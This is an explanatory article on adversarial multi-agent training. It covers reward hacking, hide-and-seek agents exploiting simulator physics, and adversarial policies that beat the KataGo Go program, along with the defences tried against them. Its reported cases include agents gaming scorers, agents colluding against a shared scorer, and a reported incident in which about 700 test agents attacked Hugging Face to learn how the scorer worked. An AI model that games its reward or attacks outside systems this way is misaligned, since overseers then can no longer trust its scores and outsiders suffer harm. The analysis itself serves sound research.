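# Reward design in adversarial multi-agent training, and whether exploits build capability or only raise the score

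## How agents train against each other, and two readings of an exploit

In adversarial multi-agent training, AI agents improve by working against one another. For example, one agent hides while another seeks, or one writes problems that another tries to solve. The best-known results come from board games. Programs that learned mostly by playing themselves reached expert level at backgammon in the 1990s and later surpassed the best humans at Go and chess. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, partly because good human-written training material is running short.

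Adversarial training is meant to make each agent improve in response to the other's progress. But agents are trained to raise a score, and they often find ways to do so that nobody intended, called exploits. An exploit can be read as a move in an arms race, which the other side can only answer by getting better, or as the use of a flaw in the setup that lets the score rise without any gain in ability. Both kinds occur, sometimes in the same experiment.

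### How reward changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to earn more of it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each possible action. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page, describes the simplest method: push up the probability of actions that lead to a higher total reward, and push down the probability of actions that lead to a lower one. In symbols, training moves the policy in the direction

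g = E[ A · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the network that makes the action more likely, and A (the "advantage") is how much better the action turned out than expected. E means the average over many tries.

A simulated wrestler might charge in half its bouts and wait in the other half. If charging earns more than waiting, A is positive for charging, and after the update the wrestler charges slightly more often. After thousands of updates it may do little else. The formula doesn't account for why charging earned more, so the update is the same whether a charge worked because the opponent was off balance or because the simulator miscounted falls. The policy also becomes less random as training goes on, so it can settle on an early lucky find and stop searching for something better.

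The reward depends on an outcome signal, meaning whatever decides who won or whether an answer is right. This can be the rules of a game, a program that runs the answer and checks the output, a proof checker, or a judge (a language model whose verdict is the reward).

### Opponents that keep pace

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Work on language models also uses the term for training in which the opponents or tasks come from a second agent trained alongside the first. This broader sense is more useful here.

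*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) explains the appeal of training agents against each other with a solitaire version of Go. One player places black stones on an empty board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player discovers that the best plan is to line the edge with stones, there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the same board has kept people busy for millennia. The difficulty now comes from the opponent and increases as the opponent improves.

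It also grows at about the right speed, because an agent that plays a copy of itself always meets an opponent at its own level. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, called this a "perfect curriculum". A result from a card game gives them some support. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent trained against its own current version won 32.5% of its games against a fixed strategy called Smart, while an agent trained only against Smart won 29.9%. The margin is small, but the second agent had the advantage of training against the same opponent it was tested on.

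With language models, the opponent is usually a proposer, an agent that writes tasks for another agent, the solver, to attempt. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes the common loop. The proposer poses a question, the solver answers, and a verifier turns the result into a reward. Where there is no verifier, the reward depends on how consistently the solver gives the same answer over repeated attempts. Both agents update on that reward. Frameworks differ mainly in what they reward the proposer for. Some use the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, and others use regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the solver's score.

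### The argument for adversarial pressure

Any fixed test has flaws, such as a question type that gives away its answer or a part of the map where nothing goes wrong. An agent that trains on the test long enough will tend to find these flaws, and because the test doesn't change, exploiting them keeps earning reward.

Suppose the test is replaced with an opponent that gains when the agent loses. If the agent relies on a lazy habit, the opponent gets more reward by attacking it, and the same update rule that taught the agent the habit now makes the attack more common. Once the habit stops earning reward, the agent has to drop or repair it, and the repair gives the opponent a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call the result an arms race, and point out that in self-play the agent learns to exploit its own errors and then has to correct them. On this argument, the strategies that remain after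 a long run have survived attack, and an ugly exploit halfway through is a sign that the process is working.

The argument depends on conditions that don't always hold. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one and loses to another, so two learners can keep adapting to each other forever without improving. Leibo and colleagues add that forgetting can have the same effect in richer games, because an old strategy can come back if the current agent can no longer beat it. The usual remedy is to keep old versions as training opponents, but how much to rely on them seems to depend on the game. When Bansal and colleagues trained simulated two-legged sumo wrestlers, those that faced only the latest opponent won 25% of bouts on average against wrestlers trained under other schemes, while those that drew opponents from the later half of the training history won 63%. In the Big 2 experiments,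 the current opponent worked better than saved ones, which the paper attributes partly to its short training budget.

Competition can also add only so much to a poor environment, such as an empty room, where agents have little to compete over. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a large multiplayer game for training agents, describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself".

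### The argument against it

The opponent is also learning, but it isn't trained to help the agent improve. It attacks a weakness only when the attack raises its own reward, and that reward comes from the same flawed setup.

An exploit's effect on training depends largely on whether it lowers the opponent's reward. If it does and the opponent has a possible counter, the arms race continues. If no action available to the opponent can stop it, training stalls and the exploit stays. If the exploit doesn't lower the opponent's reward, training puts no pressure on the opponent to counter it. Exploiting the setup may also be easier than getting better at the task. A real skill can take thousands of small improvements, while exploiting a scoring bug may take one odd movement, and the update rule reinforces whichever the agent finds first.

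The standard example of an exploit involves no adversary. In *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

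Metric gaming is a rise in reward without a matching rise in the ability that the reward was supposed to measure. It is a case of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Most of the literature calls it "reward hacking", but definitions vary. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), applies the term to any unintended way of completing a task that yields more reward or makes the reward easier to get. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, applies it only when pursuing the stand-in reward makes the system worse at the true objective. An exploit that leaves ability unchanged would therefore count as reward hacking under OpenAI's definition but not under Laidlaw's.

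*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves a limit on how far careful design can prevent exploits. It calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. No one can therefore prove that an imperfect reward is safe against every possible policy. But if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem also doesn't show which policies training will find, so a reward that is hackable in theory can work well in practice if the bad policies are hard to reach.

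### Three outcomes

Telling which reading of an exploit is right requires a held-out measure, a test of ability that plays no part in the reward and that the agents cannot influence, because a rising score is consistent with both readings. Here are invented scores for one simulated wrestler before training and after each of three different training histories. Its old training partners are fixed as saved copies, a human referee checks the wins, and the strangers are opponents that played no part in training.

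| | Average reward | Checked wins against old training partners | Checked wins against strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50% | 30% |
| After: ability rises on the held-out measure | 80 | 80% | 60% |
| After: ability rises only against the training opponents | 80 | 80% | 30% |
| After: reward rises and ability does not | 80 | 50% | 30% |

The reward column is identical in all three histories. Reward can be even less informative in live self-play, because two equal copies split their wins about evenly however good or bad they both become. Researchers therefore use cross-play, matches between agents saved at different points of training, to see whether the later ones are stronger. But cross-play only compares agents from the same training run, so it is weaker evidence than an external test.

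Bansal and colleagues happen to supply a real instance of every row.

An agent trained in sumo wrestling then had to stay upright in gusts of wind, with no opponent and no further training. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had trained alone to walk. At the strongest force, the gap was smaller, with averages of 123 and 95 steps. The sumo agent therefore showed ability on a task it hadn't trained for, although the comparison somewhat favors it because sumo rewards staying upright when shoved and walking practice involves no shoves.

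The same paper reports the middle outcome, in which agents trained for a very long time became good against their particular opponent but failed against opponents from a separate run with a different random starting point. Training three policies together, so that each met varied opponents, made two-legged wrestlers clearly stronger than solo self-play did, but made little difference for four-legged ones.

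The last row came from a helper reward. A beginner that can't walk will almost never win a bout by accident, so Bansal and colleagues added small rewards at every step for basics such as standing, and then faded them out:

reward at step t = α · (helper reward) + (1 − α) · (result of the match, paid at the end)

with α falling from 1 to 0 early in training. In a comparison run they left the helper reward on throughout. In a penalty shoot-out game the defender then learned to stand up and never learned to defend. The kicker in that condition learned to carry the ball into the goal instead of kicking it, which a properly trained defender stopped easily. One setup had thus produced two different outcomes. The defender collected reward for a skill that was beside the point, and the kicker got good at beating a defender who didn't defend. A verdict on "the run" would miss this, so the test has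 to go agent by agent.

### When agents have no reason to fight

The argument for adversarial pressure assumes that one agent's gain hurts the other. This is always true in a zero-sum game, where the payoffs add up to zero. At the other extreme, all the agents share a single reward. Most real setups fall somewhere in between, which can be easy to overlook. In Bansal and colleagues' sumo game, the winner gets +1000 and the loser −1000, but a draw gives both wrestlers −1000, so the game is not zero-sum. Two wrestlers that took turns falling over would average zero each, while two that always drew would average −1000. Both agents therefore have an incentive to avoid draws, even by colluding, though the paper reports no such collusion.

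When agents' interests coincide, the scorer is their natural target. In a zero-sum contest, an agent that fools the scorer takes reward from its opponent, so the opponent has a reason to expose the trick. If both agents gain from the trick, neither has a reason to expose it, and each does better when the other learns it too. For example, if a proposer and a solver both earn reward whenever the solver's answer passes, the easiest policy for the pair is for the proposer to ask only trivial questions.

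Agents can also end up on the same side without a designer putting them there. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents under test attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that they apparently did so to learn how the test's scorer worked. This was an evaluation, not adversarial training, so it is evidence about agents with a common objective and only weak evidence about self-play. But OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced similar cheating, which may have contributed to the attack.

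### Why the outcome signal sets the order

When an outcome signal is hard to fool, an agent mostly can't raise its score by exploiting the scorer, so a rising score is better evidence of capability. The nine cases below therefore start with games that have fixed rules, move to tasks marked by a program or proof checker, and end with tasks graded by a language model. This order also helps to show whether a failure comes from the scorer or the agent. The rules of Go decide every game unambiguously, so if a strong Go program has high exploitability (it loses badly to an opponent trained specifically to beat it), the scorer can't be the cause.

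Language-model research has mostly stayed near the strict end. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. This may be because language models are unreliable judges. In the paper's own test, nine models judged 150 examples built around padding, fancy formatting or a confident tone. They averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 in accuracy without a scoring guide, and between 0.64 and 0.84 with one.

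However, a strict signal isn't enough by itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a systematic study in which self-play depended on both a reward anchored to reality and a gate that filters which tasks enter training. When either failed, training collapsed by default. A proof checker can anchor the reward, but it doesn't stop a proposer from writing correct, pointless theorems.

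Fixed rules also don't guarantee a clean signal when a physics simulator implements them. The hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the first of the cases, produced up to six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. It also produced agents that were "very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies" in their simulated world.

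## Hide-and-seek agents that exploited a physics simulator

In September 2019, OpenAI published *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, which describes a well-known example of competition producing tool use. Simulated agents learned to build forts, climb into them with ramps and ride around on boxes, though they were never rewarded for touching objects. They also found several ways to exploit the physics engine, the program that computes how simulated objects move and collide.

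### The game and its reward

Two teams of one to three agents each played in a square arena with rooms, boxes and ramps. An agent could move, turn, grab an object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Agents perceived only what was in front of them and in their line of sight, as data about each object rather than camera images.

Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. At each later step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Because the hiders shared the same reward, a hider gained nothing by staying hidden while a teammate was visible.

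An agent that strayed too far outside the play area also received a reward of −10. Otherwise the game was zero-sum, and the reward had no term for building, climbing or locking anything.

### Six phases of strategy

At first the hiders learned to run away and the seekers learned to chase them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together and against walls to make shelters, and running around the arena no longer helped the seekers much. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to move a ramp to the shelter wall, climb it and jump in. Within 10 million more games, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

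The researchers suspected at that point that the experiment had run its course, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The next new strategy came roughly 270 million games later, after about 380 million in total. The seekers, who couldn't unlock the ramps but could still climb them, learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. OpenAI called this "box surfing". By 458 million games, the hiders had learned to lock the boxes before the seekers could use them.

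Competition seems to have made this behaviour purposeful. OpenAI also trained agents in the same world without the game, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. Those agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose. This comparison is only suggestive, because it relies on watching the agents rather than on a measurement.

The agents did not always go through all six phases. When OpenAI used much less experience for each update, they never reached the ramp-locking phase in the allotted number of games. They also went through fewer phases in arenas with less random variation.

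The reward gave a poor picture of all this. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the new defence. (The fall also suggests that the defence didn't work every time.)

### Tool use and exploits

Shelters, ramps and locks all worked as the designers intended. The researchers had expected the agents to build forts, and none of the first four phases surprised them.

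Box surfing depended on how the simulator moved agents. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, and the simulator applied that force even when the agent wasn't standing on the floor. An agent on top of a box could therefore grab the box and push itself forward, carrying the box along. A person standing on a crate can't do this. In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Bowen Baker, the project's lead researcher, told Benson that box surfing was probably the team's biggest surprise. Quanta described it as creative tool use, while the paper lists it among the agents' exploits of inaccuracies in the environment. Both descriptions seem fair. The hiders countered box surfing with an ability they already had, so the designers didn't need to change anything.

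Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other exploits that OpenAI reported.

**Endless running.** When the game had no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it indefinitely. This stopped because the designers added a penalty, not because the seekers learned to counter it.

Hiders found that they could push a ramp through the outer wall if they held it at certain angles. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* describes this as getting rid of the ramps "for good". None of these accounts describes a way for the seekers to counter this, and it is hard to see what that would be. The paper describes a variant of the game that penalised taking objects outside, which would discourage the trick.

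Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them into the air. There is no report of hiders learning a specific counter to this exploit. But the launch needs a ramp, and hiders in the main experiment had learned to lock ramps away, so they could probably have learned to prevent it.

In another variant, which added food to the game, the hiders learned to trap the seekers during the preparation phase. The physics worked correctly, but the rules gave the hiders an unfair advantage by letting them act while the seekers couldn't move.

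### When the other team has no answer

Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena and pushing it through the wall both keep the seekers from using it, but they have very different effects on training.

Seekers could still climb a locked ramp, and they eventually used one to get onto a box, which was too tall to climb otherwise. If the hiders had removed every ramp instead, the seekers could not have box surfed, and the hiders would have had no reason to learn to lock the boxes. The contest would probably have ended two phases early, with the hiders winning.

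Because of the update rule, designers can't rely on training to fix this. If the hiders' trick always works, a seeker scores −144 whatever it does and learns to predict −144. Every action then has an advantage of zero, so the seeker has nothing to learn from. The hiders have little left to learn either, because they already receive the maximum of 144. Their high score is almost no evidence of how well they hide.

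An exploit extends the contest if the opponent can counter it. Otherwise the contest ends, and someone has to change the environment, as OpenAI did by penalizing agents for leaving the play area.

An exploit that opponents will eventually counter can look the same for a long time as one they can't. Someone who stopped the experiment after 200 million games would have seen hiders locking the ramps away and seekers with no reply, and might reasonably have concluded that no reply existed. Studying the rules wouldn't necessarily have helped, since OpenAI says it didn't know its environment supported some of the strategies that emerged. A pause in the arms race is therefore weak evidence that an exploit is unanswerable. There is a better case that ramp removal is unanswerable, because it takes away the object that every known counter-strategy needed.

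An exploit that opponents can counter doesn't necessarily build general capability. The hiders' final skill was locking boxes so that the seekers couldn't surf on them. This made the hiders better at the game, but the skill is useful mainly in worlds with the same odd physics.

### What carried over to other tasks

OpenAI used five new tasks in the same kind of simulated world to test whether hide-and-seek had given the agents wider ability. It trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with two baselines. One baseline started from scratch, and the other had first been trained to explore, using the reward described above for rarely visited situations.

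| Task | What the agent had to do | How hide-and-seek training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects move out of sight and report how many went left or right | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order that it had to discover | Slightly better than both baselines |
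| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around an object | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

Hide-and-seek training helped on three of the five tasks, but OpenAI wrote that it "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time" (how long learning takes).

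The most striking result is that the hide-and-seek agents learned to build a shelter around an object more slowly than a network trained from scratch, even though hiders had been building shelters since about the 25-millionth game. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were entangled, which made them hard to adapt. The paper suggests that the gains on the other tasks came from reusing what the agents had learned about perceiving their world, not skills such as building.

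The tests measure how quickly a network can be retrained for a new use, so they could miss a skill the agents have. In the game, the hiders visibly moved boxes with precision. But an ability that works only when the reward, the opponents and the arena are all familiar is narrow. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised this point with Quanta when he asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them the general problem-solving ability of higher animals.

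The test results suggest that the agents learned narrow skills, since they improved a great deal against the opponents they trained with but only a little elsewhere. Box surfing isn't obviously to blame, because the intended skill of building shelters didn't transfer well either. Fixing the simulator would have removed the exploits but might not have made the remaining skills more general. OpenAI expected better transfer from more diverse environments, where agents would have to use each skill in more than one context.

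### The same game with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the players. Unlike the 2019 agents, which began as random networks, GPT-6 Astra had already learned about walls, ramps and hiding places from its training data.

The game also differed in having one hider and one seeker, who took turns. The hider arranged the scene, then handed control to the seeker. Each agent saw only first-person images, which a neural network generated from the simulator's geometry. It had no coordinates and could not see what its opponent had seen. It acted by writing short Python programs.

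The agents in *AgentGarten* improved by writing notes, whereas the networks in the 2019 experiment changed after each batch of games. Each side started with an empty "playbook". After a round of five games, it reviewed its programs and the images it had seen, worked out what had gone wrong, and added short files of advice to the playbook for the next round.

The hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4, and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again. Each round had five games, so these milestones took at most 20 and 50 games respectively. In 2019, they took about 25 million and 100 million games.

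*AgentGarten* describes this contrast in its abstract as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but warns in the body against treating the numbers as a direct ratio. The warning is right because the 2019 agents had to discover from nothing that a ramp can be climbed, while GPT-6 Astra started with that concept and had to get a particular ramp to a particular wall using only what it could see. The comparison counts the earlier agents' millions of games but not the pretraining that took their place for GPT-6 Astra. The pretraining data may even have included accounts of the original experiment, which received wide press coverage.

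The evidence is also more limited. The comparison covers two of the six phases, building shelters and using ramps, and leaves out locking ramps away, box surfing and the defence against box surfing. The milestones record when a behaviour first appeared, not how reliably the agents could repeat it or how often it won. The paper reports no run without the playbooks, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the agents learning through practice and how much from a capable model eventually making a good attempt.

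The new study is therefore much less informative than the old one about what adversarial pressure adds. The 2019 agents had no other source for the idea of using a ramp, so its appearance shortly after the shelters was good evidence that the shelters had created the need for it. A pretrained seeker facing a wall might try the ramp whether or not its opponent had improved. A comparison run against a hider that never updated its playbook would help separate the effect of pretraining from that of adversarial pressure.

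## Superhuman Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

Go has only a few simple rules and no physics engine to exploit. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and a count of stones and territory at the end decides the winner. A program that keeps winning is therefore very likely to be good at Go. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that a very strong player can still have serious weaknesses. They trained a program that plays like a beginner, yet wins 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

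### Learning from wins and losses

KataGo trains much like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi through self-play. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position.

Before each move, the program also searches ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At each of its own turns in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

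V + α · p · √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average winning estimate among the positions already examined after that move, p is the probability that the network gave to the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has barely tried. On the opponent's turns, the program uses the same network and assumes that the opponent wants the opposite result.

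KataGo plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then pushes the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search rated highest, and its estimate of the chance of winning towards the actual result. Because the search usually picks better moves than the network alone, copying it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. The network also learns to predict a few other things, such as who will own each point on the board, but these only speed up training, and what counts as good play still depends entirely on who won.

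Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

### The attack on KataGo

The researchers froze KataGo so it could no longer learn, and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary started as a random network and trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and deeper search as its win rate rose.

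The adversary played by the normal rules of Go. Its makers could not read the weights of KataGo's network, but they could run the network on any position, and the adversary's search used it to predict KataGo's replies.

The first successful attack took little training. The adversary claimed one corner and left stray stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, so it lost. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. Human players would normally have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them before counting. However, KataGo had trained under these computer rules, among others, and was configured to use them.

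The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that stopped it from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. (The patch opened a hole of its own. KataGo now had to play in some positions where the right move was to pass, and another adversary learned to set those positions up.)

When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, they got a much more serious attack, which they call a cyclic attack. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. A human could capture the small group inside the ring first. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months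 might find a saving move.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games to the adversary, which used 600 visits throughout. At 4,096 visits, already enough to play well beyond the level of the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each at the last point where it could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

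The search formula suggests why. Extra visits go to moves with a high V or a high p, and the network produces both numbers. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the moves that would save it don't get a high V or p, so most of the extra search goes to other moves.

Training the ring attack took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), far less compute than training KataGo took. Wang and colleagues put it at 14% of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 10% because it uses a higher estimate for KataGo.

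### Gaming or a real weakness?

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and when the researchers let the public play it online for a month, it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. If its reward was meant to measure Go ability, this is a very clear case of metric gaming, because the adversary scored near the maximum against one of the best players in the world but had almost no ability against anyone else.

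The reward was meant to find weaknesses in KataGo, and there is good evidence that it found a real one. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponent.

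The strategy is also simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs. The attack therefore probably doesn't rely on an exact arrangement of stones that confuses one network.

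The passing attack is a weaker case than the ring attack because it depended on a convention for counting stones that human players don't use, though KataGo did misjudge the position badly. The ring attack would win under any normal version of the rules.

The adversary had about a million games to practise against an opponent that couldn't adapt. Nobody has ever tested a human champion that way, and a champion might have weaknesses too. This arguably makes the contest unfair, but it doesn't explain why KataGo fails in positions that a beginner could handle. Tseng and colleagues used this comparison with human play to define a standard they call human robustness. A Go program meets it if there is no point in any game at which a human of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested met it.

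Some readers drew a stronger conclusion, as in the title of a forum explainer, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. That probably goes too far. KataGo's strength against people who play ordinary Go is genuine, and a held-out measure such as games against professionals would confirm it. Such games measure average performance, whereas exploitability measures the worst case:

exploitability = (result of the best possible opponent) − (result if both sides play perfectly)

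Two perfect players who swapped colours between games would each win half. An adversary that wins 97% therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. It could be higher, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute the best possible opponent. For the same reason, a failed attack doesn't prove that a program is safe.

### Why self-play missed it

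Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can miss a weakness. Suppose each version of a learner always plays a single move, and trains until it beats the previous version.

| Step | Learner plays | Against its previous version | Against an opponent that picks at random | Against an opponent trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | – | Breaks even | Loses every game |
| 1 | Paper | Wins every game | Breaks even | Loses every game |
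| 2 | Scissors | Wins every game | Breaks even | Loses every game |
| 3 | Rock | Wins every game | Breaks even | Loses every game |

The learner wins every game against its latest opponent, but after three steps it returns to its starting strategy, and its exploitability stays at the maximum throughout.

This can happen because strength in rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive: A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show that the result of a match can be split into two parts. In simplified form,

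result of A against B = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B)

where r is a player's average result against all opponents, and c is whatever the ratings leave unexplained. When c is small, beating the latest opponent means that r has gone up, and self-play makes progress. In rock-paper-scissors every r is zero, so c decides everything and self-play can go round forever.

Most games fall in between. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games such as Go become more transitive as players get better. They picture such a game as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width the amount of cycling, which narrows to a point at the top. If so, a program as strong as KataGo should rarely lose to weaker players. Wang and colleagues found a clear exception: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. In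 the formula, r heavily favours KataGo, but c is large enough to reverse the result. Both findings could be right, because strong players may rarely form cycles with one another and still lose to a weak player trained only to beat them.

KataGo's later versions are stronger than its earlier ones, so its problem also differs from that of the rock-paper-scissors learner in the table, which cycles through the same strategies. Cross-play, which researchers also use on language models that debate, would reveal the learner's problem because its earlier paper version would beat its later rock version. It would probably not reveal KataGo's, because the old and new versions share the blind spot and none of them attacks it.

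A copy of KataGo playing another copy is unlikely to try the ring attack, because the attack starts by giving up stones and territory, which its network rates as losing. If a ring did appear, both copies would misjudge it in the same way. Rings are rare in ordinary play, so the network gets few results that would correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only against an equal that reasons identically may discourage exploration.

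KataGo may have lost some accidental protection as it got stronger. Partway through its training, the adversary became good at beating late versions of KataGo playing without search, while its win rate against a very early version fell. The researchers think the early version often played unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and that some of these happened to save the group under attack.

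### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions with a ring attack already under way. This stopped the original adversary almost completely. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

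Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. They trained a new or updated adversary against each finished program. The compute figures below include the training of any earlier adversary they started from.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
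| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

**Training on known positions.** By May 2024 KataGo had trained on ring positions for about 17 months, but it still lost to an attack that used a bigger, more oblong ring. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. It would needlessly give away two stones in a line of play that depended on taking one back, even though a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did worse against deeper search.

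**Repeated attack and defence.** Wu's method covers only the positions that someone has thought to add, so Tseng and colleagues automated the search for weaknesses. They trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat its latest attacker in most games and could still beat the earlier ones. Researchers also use this kind of alternation to harden language models.

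That is real progress, unlike the circling in rock-paper-scissors, but it didn't carry over to new attacks. The final adversary won with a ring that differed from earlier ones in ways a human would hardly notice. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with about 5% of the compute used to train the program. The defence did help against this adversary when KataGo searched more deeply, and the adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play, since the hardened program lost 66% of its games against the KataGo it started from.

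KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top humans when searching deeply, and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played a program of this type, still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games against the program using a much deeper search. The relative cost in the table is high mostly because the researchers trained the new program so briefly.

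This result makes self-play a more likely cause, as Tseng and colleagues point out, but the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally. A strong Go program trained in some other way would be a better test.

### Opponents that train only to find weaknesses

The usual remedy for cycling is to train against old versions as well as the current one, and this works for the rock-paper-scissors learner. When the pool of old versions holds rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, no single move beats it on average, and a player that picks from the pool at random has zero exploitability. But the pool has to contain the right strategies. If no version had ever played scissors, the learner could settle on paper and never discover that scissors beats it. A pool of past KataGo versions would have this problem, because none of them plays the ring attack.

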